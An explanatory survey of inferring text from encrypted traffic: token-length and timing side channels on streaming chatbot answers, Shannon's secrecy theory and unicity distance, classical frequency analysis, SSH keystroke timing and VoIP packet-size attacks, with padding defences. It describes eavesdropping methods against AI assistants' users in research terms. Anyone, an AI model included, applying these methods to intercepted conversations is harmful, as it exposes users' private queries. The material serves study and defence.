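# Inferring text from encrypted streams by the lengths, timings and counts of common tokens

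## What an observer of encrypted text can measure

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length, when it is sent or how many other messages are sent with it. An observer can often use this information to guess at the text. This works because language is repetitive. A few dozen words make up a large part of a typical English page, and most possible strings of words never occur. Codebreakers used this regularity against handwritten ciphers long before computers existed, and researchers have since applied it to encrypted phone calls, web pages and, from 2024, chatbot answers.

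*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) introduces its attack on AI assistants with a short exchange. A user asks a chatbot whether a rash is contagious, and it replies, "I need more details about your rash. Where is it ..." Someone who records the encrypted traffic on the same Wi-Fi network can't read the words, but can work out the size of each piece of the reply with a little arithmetic. The sizes are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1 for the first sentence and 6, 3, 3, 1, 4, 5, 5, 3, 5, 5, 1 for the second. "I" has size 1, "need" has size 5 because the space before it counts, "details" has size 8 and the full stop has size 1. The eavesdropper can also tell that the reply came in nineteen pieces, because the recording contains nineteen arrival times.

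The pieces are *tokens*, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A token may be a word, part of a word (rare words are usually split, common ones kept whole) or a punctuation mark. The sizes and times form a *side channel*, a measurable by-product of a system that reveals something about the data the system protects. In older cryptographic work, attackers often worked out secret keys from a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. An *observer* is someone who can measure encrypted traffic, or hardware shared with other users, but cannot decrypt anything. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives as examples an internet provider, a government agency and a stranger on a coffee shop's Wi-Fi.

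### Why sizes survive encryption

Chatbot traffic normally travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web browsing. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, states that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". The protocol cuts outgoing data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one separately. Each record begins with a short unencrypted header that includes the record's length. That length is the total size of the content, any padding (meaningless data added to disguise the size), one byte for the type of content and whatever the cipher adds.

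Without padding, everything in that sum except the content normally stays fixed for the life of a connection. McDonald and Bar Or therefore write

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where the plaintext is the readable data, the ciphertext is its encrypted form and $C$ is a small constant. Because $C$ is the same for every message, it drops out as soon as the observer compares one message with another. Some ciphers blur the relation a little. A block cipher works in fixed blocks, typically of 16 bytes, and rounds the total up, which would have hidden most of the differences among tokens between one and eight characters long. The stream-type ciphers in modern TLS encrypt any number of bytes without rounding, so a difference of one letter shows up as a difference of one byte.

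McDonald and Bar Or stress that none of this is a flaw in TLS's cryptography. TLS serves every kind of application, and Rescorla leaves applications to decide when and how much to pad. He warns that robust defences will probably add delay and traffic. He also says that an observer can learn most from lengths and timings when only a few messages are possible, as with a video server that holds a fixed set of films, but can still get usable information in more complicated cases.

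### Streaming and the clock

An observer can infer little from a single length. If the chatbot had finished its whole answer about the rash and sent it in one piece, the observer would have learned that it was 77 characters long, as a vast number of English texts are. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Streaming responses*, describes this as the default for software that calls its models. With *streaming*, the server instead sends the answer piece by piece while the model is still generating the rest, so the user can start reading right away. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* documents the same option for its Claude models. Both companies use server-sent events, a web format in which the server holds a connection open and sends small messages over it.

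The services that Weiss and colleagues examined sent each new token as soon as the model produced it, so an observer could measure the length of each token rather than only the length of the whole answer. Some messages held only the new token and a fixed wrapper. Others repeated the whole answer so far, in which case the growth from one message to the next is the length of the new token. If a service groups several tokens in a message, the observer can measure only their combined length. The user's question usually goes out as one message, so the observer learns much less detail about the question than about the answer.

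Streaming also exposes a clock. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks in the servers that run language models, describes two stages of work behind each answer. The model first processes the entire prompt in parallel and produces the first token; after that it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. The wait for the first token therefore reflects mostly the queue at the server and the work of reading the prompt, and the later gaps reflect the pace of generation. For an answer of $N$ tokens,

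$$\text{total time} = \text{time to first token} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{gap}_i .$$

The answer about the rash has one initial wait and eighteen gaps. The lengths of the gaps can reveal more than the number of tokens, because some methods that speed up generation make easily predicted tokens arrive sooner, so the timing depends partly on the text. An observer who can time only the beginning and end of an answer can still roughly estimate its token count, since longer answers take longer to generate.

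Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, put all of this into one object, the trace:

$$F = \{(t_i, s_i, d_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the $i$-th packet (the unit in which a network carries data), $s_i$ its size and $d_i$ its direction, to or from the user. They assume a passive observer, who records traffic without altering it and can tell where one conversation with the chatbot stops and the next begins. Separating conversations is easy to arrange in an experiment but may be harder on a busy household connection.

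### A few words do most of the work

The lengths become informative once the observer knows which words are common. The basic regularity is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularised it in the 1930s; *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it back to a publication by Estoup in 1916. Rank the words of a large text from the most frequent to the least. If $f(r)$ is the frequency of the word at rank $r$, then

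$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1,$$

so the second word should be about half as common as the first and the tenth about a tenth as common. Norvig, in *English Letter Frequency Counts*, tallied 743.8 billion words of running text from Google's scanned books. His ten commonest words appear below, beside the share that each would have if it followed the law exactly, with $\alpha = 1$ and "the" as the starting point.

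| Rank | Word | Share of running text | Share under an exact law | Length with leading space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 7.14% | 7.14% | 4 |
| 2 | of | 4.16% | 3.57% | 3 |
| 3 | and | 3.04% | 2.38% | 4 |
| 4 | to | 2.60% | 1.79% | 3 |
| 5 | in | 2.27% | 1.43% | 3 |
| 6 | a | 2.06% | 1.19% | 2 |
| 7 | is | 1.13% | 1.02% | 3 |
| 8 | that | 1.08% | 0.89% | 5 |
| 9 | for | 0.88% | 0.79% | 4 |
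| 10 | it | 0.77% | 0.71% | 3 |

This loose fit is typical. In *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2015) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. One version passed their statistical test over the whole range of frequencies for more than 40% of the books, which they considered a remarkable success for a formula with a single adjustable number. In *Complex systems approach to natural language*, Stanisz, Drożdż and Kwapień (2024) report that the law holds in most of the languages that linguists have checked but tends to break down for the most frequent words. Much of that discrepancy disappears when they treat punctuation marks as words, as language models already do.

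The concentration of text in a few common words matters more to an observer than the exact exponent. In Norvig's list of 97,565 distinct words, the top ten account for a quarter of all running text and the top fifty for about 40%. The list comes from books, so the order would shift a little in other kinds of text, such as chatbot answers. Knowing a word's length narrows the possibilities further. The list includes 662 two-letter words, nearly every possible pair of letters, because it counts initials and abbreviations. Yet "of", "to" and "in" make up half of all two-letter words in running text, and seventeen words make up more than nine tenths. An observer who knows only that a word has two letters can guess "of" and be right almost one time in four.

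Long words are harder to identify by length. Together, 14,392 distinct seven-letter words make up 7.9% of running text, and none is among the fifty most common words. An observer can easily identify "of" and "the" by length but learns little from the length of "details", and the words a user would want to keep private are mostly the rarer ones.

### Many texts fit one trace

A trace on its own almost never determines a text, because the number of texts that fit it grows quickly with each unknown word. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", where the observer knows that the first blank is a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so even with only two words missing, there are at least 880 × 905 = 796,400 ways to complete the sentence.

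What selects among the candidates is knowledge of which texts people and machines actually produce. Bayes's rule makes the division of labour explicit. For a text $x$ and a trace $T$,

$$P(x \mid T) \propto P(T \mid x)\,P(x).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that text $x$ would have produced this trace. If the trace is a clean list of token lengths, this factor is 1 for every text whose tokens have those lengths and 0 for every other text, so the measurement can only rule texts out. The second factor, $P(x)$, is the probability of the text before any measurement, and it ranks the texts that remain. Timings are noisier than lengths and make texts more or less probable without ruling them out. An observer with a better estimate of $P(x)$ needs less information from the trace. This is why the predictability of language, which Claude Shannon called redundancy in the 1940s,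 matters so much to secrecy.

The rash answer illustrates both factors. The reconstruction shown by Weiss and colleagues has "some details" instead of "more details" and "feel like" instead of "look like". The words that differ have the same length, so measuring lengths cannot distinguish them, and the attacker picked the wrong one of two likely phrases. The reconstruction gets "rash" right, but the first sentence alone gives little reason to prefer it to "case" or "trip", which are just as long. The second sentence helps, since people rarely ask where a case is and what it looks like. An observer who knew that the user had been reading about skin complaints could infer "rash" even more easily.

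### Wording, meaning and topic

An observer who "recovers the text" may recover the exact wording, the meaning in different words that convey the same facts, or only the topic, for instance that the conversation concerned a skin complaint. Recovering the wording also reveals the meaning and the topic, but knowing the topic is not enough to know the meaning. Studies test for these three results in different ways.

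Weiss and colleagues measured wording by edit distance, which counts single-character changes, and by ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences. For topic, they used a separate model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, then computed how closely the lists for the original and the reconstruction aligned, on a scale from −1 to 1. To find a cut-off, they showed 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people and asked whether each reconstruction captured the content or topic of the original. Most said yes once the similarity passed about 0.5. The researchers defined the *attack success rate* as the share of texts above that cut-off. Other studies use different cut-offs, so success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly.

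The paper's examples show how much a reconstruction can differ from the original and still pass the similarity threshold. One reconstruction, about the signs of depression in young adults, matches the original word for word. Another changes "important legal considerations" for couples planning a divorce to "potential legal considerations" for someone planning a divorce, which loses almost no meaning. A third changes "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function" to a sentence about "sleep patterns", and it also counts as a success, with a similarity of 0.66. The word lengths are identical in the two versions, since "liver" and "sleep" both have five letters and "function" and "patterns" both have eight. Eight of the ten words are correct, but the two errors change the medical content. A high overlap of words may therefore reflect little more than how easy the common words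 are to guess. The topic test is also lenient, because a sentence about alcohol and health can pass it while making a different claim from the original.

An observer who wants only the topic doesn't need to reconstruct the text. McDonald and Bar Or train a classifier to decide whether a prompt concerns one chosen subject. This is close to Rescorla's easy case, in which there are few possibilities to tell apart. The answer can be all a hostile observer needs in places where merely discussing certain subjects carries risk, which is the situation McDonald and Bar Or have in mind.

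Pouryousef and colleagues used only sizes, times and directions to sort prompts into six similarly coarse categories, including code generation, summarisation and mathematical reasoning. Their mean accuracy was 76.7%, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The traffic covers 60,000 interactions but only sixty different prompts, ten per category, which is a narrow sample of what people ask. The categories also describe tasks more than subjects, so a correct label would not distinguish a summary of a medical report from a summary of a novel. From the same recordings, they identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had written the answer, but that figure reflects how the models generate and deliver text rather than what the text says.

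## Frequency analysis and Shannon's theory of secrecy, to 1949

The oldest known text on codebreaking is a treatise by the philosopher al-Kindi, which Muslim Heritage's *Arab Origins of Cryptology* dates to about 850. A team led by the researcher Mrayati first published it in Arabic in 1987, along with other early manuscripts on ciphers, most of them from an archive in Istanbul. According to Simon Singh's *Arab Code Breakers*, the treatise also contains the earliest known discussion of statistics.

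Al-Kindi was attacking the *substitution cipher*, in which the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter or symbol, using the same replacements throughout. The list of replacements is the *key*. Because each letter is always replaced in the same way, a common letter becomes a common symbol. The translation in *Arabic Analysis of the Alphabet* describes the method. The codebreaker takes a fairly long ordinary text in the same language as the secret message and ranks its letters from most to least frequent, then ranks the symbols of the message in the same way. The codebreaker reads the most common symbol as the most common letter, the next symbol as the next letter, and so on.

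Al-Kindi knew that frequency analysis fails on short messages. He explained that in a long text, a letter that is scarce in one passage is plentiful in another, but a short message may not even contain the whole alphabet. For short messages, he advised learning which letters of the language combine with each other and which do not, and testing each guess against the neighbouring symbols. He treated verse separately because metre fixes the number of letters in each line, so line length is also a clue.

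Here is a short English message in such a cipher, with the spaces between words left in to make it easier:

`LCCI XI IBC TXIC XI ICM XMA GZFMT IBC SCIICZ`

In the 35-symbol ciphertext, the letter I occurs nine times, C eight, X four and M three. The frequency table that Shannon used in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) puts E at 13.1% of English letters, T at 10.5% and A at 8.2%. Matching the symbols to letters by rank gives the first line below.

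| Guess | Message so far |
|---|---|
| I = e, C = t, X = a | `.tte ae e.t .aet ae et. a.. ..... e.t .teet.` |
| I = t, C = e, X = a | `.eet at t.e .ate at te. a.. ..... t.e .ette.` |
| also B = h, M = n, A = d | `.eet at the .ate at ten and ...n. the .ette.` |

The first line can't be right, because "ae" appears twice as a whole word. Swapping the letters assigned to the two most common symbols turns it into "at". Now "t.e" appears twice and is almost certainly "the", and reading M as "n" makes sense of both "ten" and "and". The last word looks like "letter" or "better", so Z is "r". T has to fit both ".ate" and ".r.n.", which suggests "gate" and "bring". The message is "meet at the gate at ten and bring the letter". However, "feet" and "wring" fit the pattern as well as "meet" and "bring" do. The symbols for the first letters of these words occur only once each, so the codebreaker has to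 choose by meaning.

### Defences against counting

A clerk can defeat a simple count by giving common letters several symbols each, known as *homophones*. Suppose the clerk divides about a hundred symbols among the letters by frequency, so that E gets thirteen, T ten, H five and Q one. If the clerk picks among each letter's symbols at random, each of E's symbols makes up about 1% of the message, much like the symbols for other common letters, and E no longer stands out. The word "the" now has 10 × 5 × 13 = 650 possible spellings, so it stops showing up as a repeated group too.

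A symbol's neighbours still provide clues to the letter it represents. One of U's two or three symbols nearly always follows Q's single symbol, and the thirteen symbols for E all have similar neighbours. With enough text, a codebreaker can work out which symbols represent the same letter.

European courts relied for centuries on the *nomenclator*, which combined a cipher alphabet with a list of code symbols for whole words and names. One symbol might stand for "the" and another for "the king". This kept the words most helpful to a codebreaker out of the spelled-out text, so an ambassador's name could not be worked out from its letters. But each symbol had a fixed meaning, and because of Zipf's law, the symbols for a few common words soon stood out. The spelled-out text around them helped to identify them. A name that occurred only once in a dispatch was much safer.

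Clerks also scattered *nulls*, symbols with no meaning, through their messages, much as modern software adds padding. Both nulls and homophones can make the text longer, a drawback Shannon lists as "expansion of message."

### Entropy, redundancy and equivocation

In a classified report of 1945, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed a general way to measure how much harder these defences make the codebreaker's job. Diffie (2015) describes that report as the root of both Shannon's 1948 paper, which founded information theory, and his 1949 paper on secrecy. The work on ciphers came first, although the order of publication suggests that Shannon applied an existing theory of communication to them.

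Shannon measured uncertainty by *entropy*. If the possible outcomes of a choice have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a letter drawn from 26 equally likely ones has $\log_2 26 \approx 4.70$ bits.

English text is more predictable than random letters. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated that knowing the letter frequencies reduces the uncertainty about a letter to 4.14 bits. Also knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56 bits, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. A calculation from word frequencies gave 2.62 bits a letter. Shannon measured the effect of longer patterns by having people guess a passage letter by letter, giving them the right answer after each attempt. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the reader guessed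 89 correctly. The mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at roughly one bit a letter, based on experiments in which readers knew the previous hundred letters.

*Redundancy* is the gap between what a letter could carry and what it does carry. If $R$ is the entropy per letter of real text, then

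$$D = \log_2 26 - R .$$

The value depends on how much context $R$ takes into account. In 1949 Shannon used a redundancy of about 2.3 bits a letter, based on patterns up to eight letters long. Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996) gives 1.5 bits as the long-run figure cryptographers usually use for $R$ in 26-letter English, which makes $D$ about 3.2 bits.

*Equivocation* is the uncertainty that remains after an observation. For a key $K$ and a ciphertext $E$, it is

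$$H(K \mid E) = -\sum_{E,K} P(E,K)\,\log_2 P(K \mid E).$$

Shannon measured a codebreaker's uncertainty about the key in bits, with zero meaning certainty. He worked through an example with a Caesar cipher, which shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed number of places and so has only 26 keys. The text, picked at random from a book, began "creases to". The codebreaker starts with 4.7 bits of uncertainty, which falls to 4.1 after one letter of ciphertext, 3.2 after two, 2.0 after three, 0.9 after four and zero after five. After four letters, two readings remain and the wrong one is more likely, at 63%, but the fifth letter rules it out.

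### How much ciphertext is enough

Someone who has the message and the key can produce the ciphertext, and someone who has the ciphertext and the key can recover the message. Both pairs therefore contain the same information. Since the sender chooses the key independently of the message $M$,

$$H(M) + H(K) = H(E) + H(K \mid E).$$

For a message of $N$ letters, $H(M)$ is about $RN$. The ciphertext is also a string of $N$ letters, so $H(E)$ can be at most $N \log_2 26$. Putting these into the equation gives

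$$H(K \mid E) \;\ge\; H(K) - DN .$$

On average, then, each letter of ciphertext removes at most $D$ bits of uncertainty about the key. If the language had no redundancy, no amount of ciphertext would reveal anything about the key.

Shannon next considered an idealised cipher for which a wrong key turns the ciphertext into a random string of letters. There are $2^{H(K)}$ equally likely keys, and about one string in $2^{DN}$ is plausible English. The expected number of wrong keys that produce plausible English is therefore about

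$$2^{H(K)} \times 2^{-DN} = 2^{H(K)-DN},$$

which falls to one at

$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D}.$$

Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*. Beyond it, the correct message is usually the only plausible one.

A 26-letter substitution cipher has $26! \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, so $H(K) = \log_2 26! \approx 88.4$ bits. With a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter, the unicity distance is $U = 88.4 / 3.2 \approx 28$ letters. The expected number of wrong keys remaining is about 22 million after 20 letters, although many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. After 30 letters, it is about 0.005.

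Shannon's own rough estimate used different inputs, about 20 decimal digits of key and 0.7 digits of redundancy per letter, and gave about 30 letters. A more careful calculation gave 27. These results matched practical experience, in which a 30-letter message nearly always had one solution and it was usually easy to find several for a 20-letter message. The simple formula is this accurate partly because two of its errors offset each other. A 28-letter message seldom uses the whole alphabet, so the observer doesn't need all 88 bits. But the opening letters have little or no context before them, so they supply less than 3.2 bits each.

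The formula also implies that a defence can either increase $H(K)$ or reduce $D$. Homophones mainly increase $H(K)$, because a hundred symbols can be shared out among the letters in so many ways that the key grows to well over 300 bits. Flattening the letter counts perfectly removes only 4.70 − 4.14 = 0.56 bits of redundancy a letter, about a sixth of the total. Shannon suggested reducing the redundancy directly by deleting as many vowels as the recipient could fill back in. He estimated that this would cut the redundancy to a third or a quarter, so the codebreaker would need three or four times as much text.

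### What the result assumes

Shannon assumed that the observer knows the type of cipher and has unlimited time and labour. The unicity distance is therefore the amount of ciphertext that determines a unique solution, even if finding it is impractical. A machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to try every key of a simple substitution cipher. Shannon treated the work of finding the solution separately and expected it to fall rapidly as more ciphertext came in. People can solve newspaper cryptograms quickly by hand because they test one letter at a time, and each wrong guess rules out a huge number of keys.

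The observer also needs an exact model of the language, since $R$ is the uncertainty left to the best possible predictor. Shannon thought that only extreme errors in the assumed probabilities would matter much. Language models have since let researchers measure $R$ on far longer texts. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used one to score 925 stories from Reddit and found an average of about 3.7 bits a token, close to Shannon's one bit a character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that predictions of web text kept improving slowly with up to about 10,000 characters of preceding text, though for poetry the improvement seemed to level off. English therefore has no single redundancy figure that fits every kind and length of text. Such long context could help an observer of a long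 correspondence, but not of a 28-letter message.

A less obvious assumption is that one key governs the whole message. Shannon compared a cipher to a noisy telephone line, but noted that the key usually comes from a finite set, while the line keeps adding new noise. A list of word lengths is more like the noisy line. Solving one symbol of a substitution cipher solves it everywhere in the message, but working out that one four-letter word is "rash" doesn't identify the next four-letter word. A longer list of lengths may therefore still have more than one reading.

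### What counts leave unsolved

Shannon estimated how much a frequency count contributes to solving a 200-letter cryptogram. The count sorts the symbols fairly reliably into four groups, from very common to very rare, but doesn't fix the order within each group. It takes only a few minutes and reduces the uncertainty about the key from about 88 bits to about 47, so more than half of it remains.

Shannon considered *probable words* one of the codebreaker's most powerful tools. These are words or phrases that the codebreaker expects in a particular message because of its context, or common words such as "the", "and" and "that". The codebreaker assumes that such a word appears at some point in the text, works out the part of the key that this implies, and checks whether that part of the key makes sense of other passages.

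Ravi and Knight (2008), in *Attacking Decipherment Problems Optimally with Low-Order N-gram Models*, tested how much context matters. They enciphered English passages with the spaces left in and had a computer find the key that gave the most probable English. Their method guaranteed the best-scoring key out of all 26!, so any errors came from the short text or the weak model of English, and not from an incomplete search. They also calculated the unicity distance for each model:

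| What the model knows about English | Bits per letter | Predicted letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of single letters | 4.19 | 173 |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | 3.51 | 74 |
| Frequencies of three-letter groups | 2.93 | 50 |
| As much as a human reader (estimate) | about 1.2 | about 25 |

The predictions were somewhat optimistic. Single-letter counts were generally not enough even with 173 letters, while the three-letter model worked well from about 64. The three-letter model does better because it takes letter order into account. For example, a model that uses only single-letter frequencies gives "the fox" and "het oxf" the same probability, since both contain the same letters, but the three-letter model makes "the fox" more than five million times as probable.

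The partial solutions also show which parts of a text tend to be solved first. One test sentence was a quotation about the average Englishman's reverence for antiquity, followed by its author's name, Peter McArthur. In a version with 42% of the letters wrong, the computer had "the" and "that he" right but rendered "average englishman" as "avelage ongrichman". With 11% wrong, "average englishman" was correct, but "antiquity" was still "antiality" and the name was "deter quarteur". With 2% wrong, the only mistakes were in "so deep a reverence", which became "so keep a reference".

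## Typing, compressed speech and compressed web traffic, 2001 to 2019

Modern ciphers encrypt the same letter differently each time it occurs, so codebreakers cannot recover text by counting symbols. But the sizes and timings of encrypted messages still follow patterns in the language, and in 2001 researchers began applying codebreakers' statistical methods to them. They started with typing, then moved on to phone calls and web traffic.

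### Gaps between keystrokes

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. It sends each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user presses the key, so the gaps between packets closely match the gaps between keystrokes. Song, Wagner and Tian (2001), in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, measured how much those gaps reveal about the keys. They concentrated on passwords, which are easy to find in the traffic because the remote computer normally sends back each typed character to display on the user's screen, but doesn't do this for a password. An observer who sees a run of keystrokes without replies can therefore tell where a password begins and how long it is.

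To measure the time between keystrokes, the researchers had people type 142 pairs of letters and digits in isolation, 30 to 40 times each. Pairs that use both hands took less than 150 milliseconds on average, since one hand can move into place while the other presses its key. Pairs typed with one hand took longer, and the slowest were a letter and a digit on the same side of the keyboard. Some pairs are easy to tell apart, such as "vo" and "vb", whose times hardly overlap. But most times fell between 50 and 250 milliseconds, and a typical pair varied by about 30 milliseconds from one attempt to the next, so the time between two keystrokes rarely identifies the pair.

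The information in a gap is the amount by which it reduces the entropy of the pair. If $q$ is the pair and $y$ the gap, this is

$$I(q;y) = H(q) - H(q \mid y).$$

A key pair chosen at random from 142 has an entropy of about 7.15 bits, and knowing the gap between the two keystrokes removed 1.2 bits on average, equivalent to cutting the list from 142 pairs to about 62. Gaps longer than 175 milliseconds were rare but revealed much more, because few pairs take that long. Most of those pairs include a digit or use the same finger twice, so timing reveals more about passwords that contain digits, which security advice often recommends.

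To decode a whole password, Song and colleagues used a *hidden Markov model*. This is a model of a hidden sequence that produces a visible one, in which each hidden item depends only on the item before it and each visible item only on the current hidden one. Here the hidden items are the character pairs $q_1, \dots, q_T$ and the visible ones are the gaps $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Bayes's rule then becomes

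$$P(q_1,\dots,q_T \mid y_1,\dots,y_T) \;\propto\; P(q_1)\,P(y_1 \mid q_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(q_t \mid q_{t-1})\,P(y_t \mid q_t).$$

The factors $P(y_t \mid q_t)$ measure how well each gap fits each pair. The factors $P(q_t \mid q_{t-1})$ measure how likely one pair is to follow another, and in a random password they only ensure that the pair after "ab" begins with "b". The Viterbi algorithm, the standard way to find the most probable sequence, works through the gaps in order and keeps only the best path to each possible pair, which avoids listing every password. The most probable sequence would rarely be right, so the researchers kept many of the best paths and produced a ranked list of candidates.

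The researchers tested this on ten random eight-character passwords, which a user had practised beforehand, with timing data from the same user. The right password was on average 2.7% of the way down the list, with a median of about 1%. They described this as a 50-fold reduction in work compared with trying passwords blindly. A blind search goes through half the possibilities on average, so that figure fits the median, while the mean gives a reduction of about 19-fold. The tests used a reduced set of characters, but the researchers estimated that a desktop computer of the time would need 1.3 days instead of 65 to find a password of eight random lower-case letters and digits.

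An observer may have no timing data from the person typing, so the researchers also tried using one person's data to guess another's passwords. Two typists took about the same time on three quarters of the key pairs, but the results were uneven. The right password was 0.1% of the way down the list of guesses in one case and 62% down in another, which is worse than a blind search would do on average.

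Song and colleagues did not test ordinary text. They noted that the 1.2 bits timing reveals about each pair looks large beside the roughly one bit of information per letter in English, but that they had calculated it for random pairs. In English, the information from timing overlaps with that from neighbouring letters, which already rule out many of the same pairs. CERT Coordination Center's *Weaknesses in the SSH protocol simplify brute-force attacks against passwords* (2001), a public security notice about the finding, referred only to "educated guesses" about what the user typed.

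Delaying each packet by a random amount fails as a defence if an observer can record the same person logging in 50 times. Averaging the recordings leaves only 20 to 40 milliseconds of noise, even if the delays range up to half a second. Song and colleagues recommended sending packets at a constant rate, such as one every 50 milliseconds, with dummy packets whenever the user isn't typing. The distant computer has to do the same to disguise its replies, so this uses about 1,280 bytes a second in each direction.

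### Packet sizes in phone calls

The software that compresses speech for internet phone calls creates a signal similar to the one created by typing. This software, called a *codec*, typically cuts the sound into 20-millisecond frames and sends each one in its own packet. Many codecs contain *codebooks*, numbered lists of stored sound patterns. For each frame, the codec sends the number of the closest pattern, along with some adjustments. A bigger codebook gives better sound but needs longer numbers. A *variable-bit-rate* codec saves space by choosing a codebook for each frame, so vowels get more bits than sounds like "s" and "f", and silence gets hardly any. The standard encryption for internet calls preserves the length of each packet, so packet sizes follow the speech.

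Monrose (2012), who worked on all three studies below, called this an "overlooked interaction of two design decisions". Each decision is harmless alone, because encryption protects a call if every packet has the same size, and an eavesdropper on an unencrypted line would have no reason to measure packet sizes.

In 2007, Wright, Ballard and colleagues, in *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic*, used packet sizes to identify the language of an internet phone call (VoIP stands for voice over internet protocol). They played recordings of 2,066 native speakers of 21 languages over an internet phone connection, a little over two minutes for most speakers. For each speaker, they counted how often each run of three packet sizes occurred, then picked the language whose speakers had the most similar counts. They picked correctly 16.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random guessing.

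Grouping packets by size raised the accuracy to 66%. The open-source codec, Speex, produced packets of nine sizes, which make 729 possible runs of three. Two minutes of speech contain too few packets to estimate so many frequencies well, so the researchers merged the sizes into three groups (the two smallest, which mostly represent silence, the middle ones and the largest) and counted runs of four. Only 47 of these patterns were useful for telling languages apart, and each occurred often enough to measure. The researchers tried several groupings and kept the one that worked best, so 66% may be somewhat optimistic.

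Accuracy also varied widely by language. The classifier recognised 14 of the languages more than 90% of the time but never identified Czech, Spanish or Vietnamese on its first guess. When it had only two languages to choose between, it was right 86.6% of the time overall. It always distinguished Brazilian Portuguese from Korean but did barely better than chance at telling Czech from Japanese.

Wright and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the phone software padded each packet up to a multiple of some fixed size.

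| Packets padded to a multiple of | Extra traffic | Language right on first guess |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 0% | 66.0% |
| 16 bytes | 8.7% | 62.5% |
| 24 bytes | 13.8% | 27.1% |
| 32 bytes | 23.9% | 27.2% |
| 64 bytes | 42.2% | 6.9% |

Padding to 16 bytes left four distinct sizes, which were enough to roughly recreate the three groups the classifier already used. Accuracy fell close to chance only with padding to 64 bytes, which made every packet the same size.

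### Searching a call for a sentence

The language of a call is often obvious from where the callers are. *Spot me if you can* (Wright, Ballard and colleagues, 2008) examined whether an observer could also tell that someone had spoken a particular sentence, which would be more intrusive.

They borrowed a type of hidden Markov model that biologists use to find members of a protein family in a database. For each position in the sentence, the model contains the likely packet sizes. It also allows for extra or missing packets, since no two people say a sentence at quite the same speed. The observer doesn't need a recording of the sentence. The researchers looked up how to pronounce each word, took packet sizes that each sound had produced in recordings of other sentences, and strung them together into a few hundred artificial examples. They then gave each stretch of a call the score

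$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(\text{packet sizes} \mid \text{target sentence})}{P(\text{packet sizes} \mid \text{other speech})}$$

and reported a match wherever the score passed a threshold.

The researchers searched recordings from TIMIT, a standard collection of American English sentences read aloud, for 122 of its sentences. On average, the search found 50% of a sentence's occurrences (its *recall*), and 51% of the matches it reported were correct (its *precision*). Both figures dropped to about 28% when the search used pronunciations from an old pocket dictionary instead of real speech. A real observer would also have to set the threshold in advance. When the researchers set it from the results for other sentences, the search found only 32% of the occurrences, but 75% of its matches were correct.

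Sentences lasting three seconds or more were the easiest to find, because a long series of packet sizes is less likely to turn up by chance. The search found 99% of the occurrences of "Young children should avoid exposure to contagious diseases", with no false alarms. It detected 63% of the target sentences for a typical speaker, but fewer than half for about a fifth of the speakers. On a moderately bad line, where noise made up a quarter of the sound, recall fell to 22% and precision to 23%.

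These figures would probably be worse in practice, because the test calls contained the target sentences far more often than ordinary calls do. The researchers made each test call by shuffling two copies of everything one speaker had read. A given sentence may never occur in hours of real conversation, while false alarms would still accumulate, so far fewer than half of the reported matches would be correct.

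Padding worked much better against sentence recognition than against language identification. Rounding packets up to 16 bytes reduced recall from 50% to 15%, and rounding to 32 bytes reduced it to 4%. Recognising a sentence requires a particular sequence of packet sizes, whereas a language can be identified from the overall proportions of a few coarse patterns, which remain detectable when sizes are less precise.

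### From sounds to a transcript

In both of those studies, the observer chose from a prepared list, of languages in the first and of sentences in the second. In *Phonotactic Reconstruction of Encrypted VoIP Conversations*, White, Matthews and colleagues (2011) tried to transcribe conversations without a list of expected sentences. They illustrate the process with the phrase "rock and roll".

The first step is to find where one sound ends and the next begins. The codec partly predicts each frame from the frames before it, so a frame often needs more bits when the sound changes. The second step is to label each stretch as one of 45 types of sound, which gives something like "rock amd roil". A model of common three-sound sequences then corrects the unlikely "amd" to "and". The third step is to place word breaks wherever neighbouring sounds never occur together inside an English word. The last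 step is to look up the dictionary words with the closest pronunciations and choose among them with a model of common three-word sequences.

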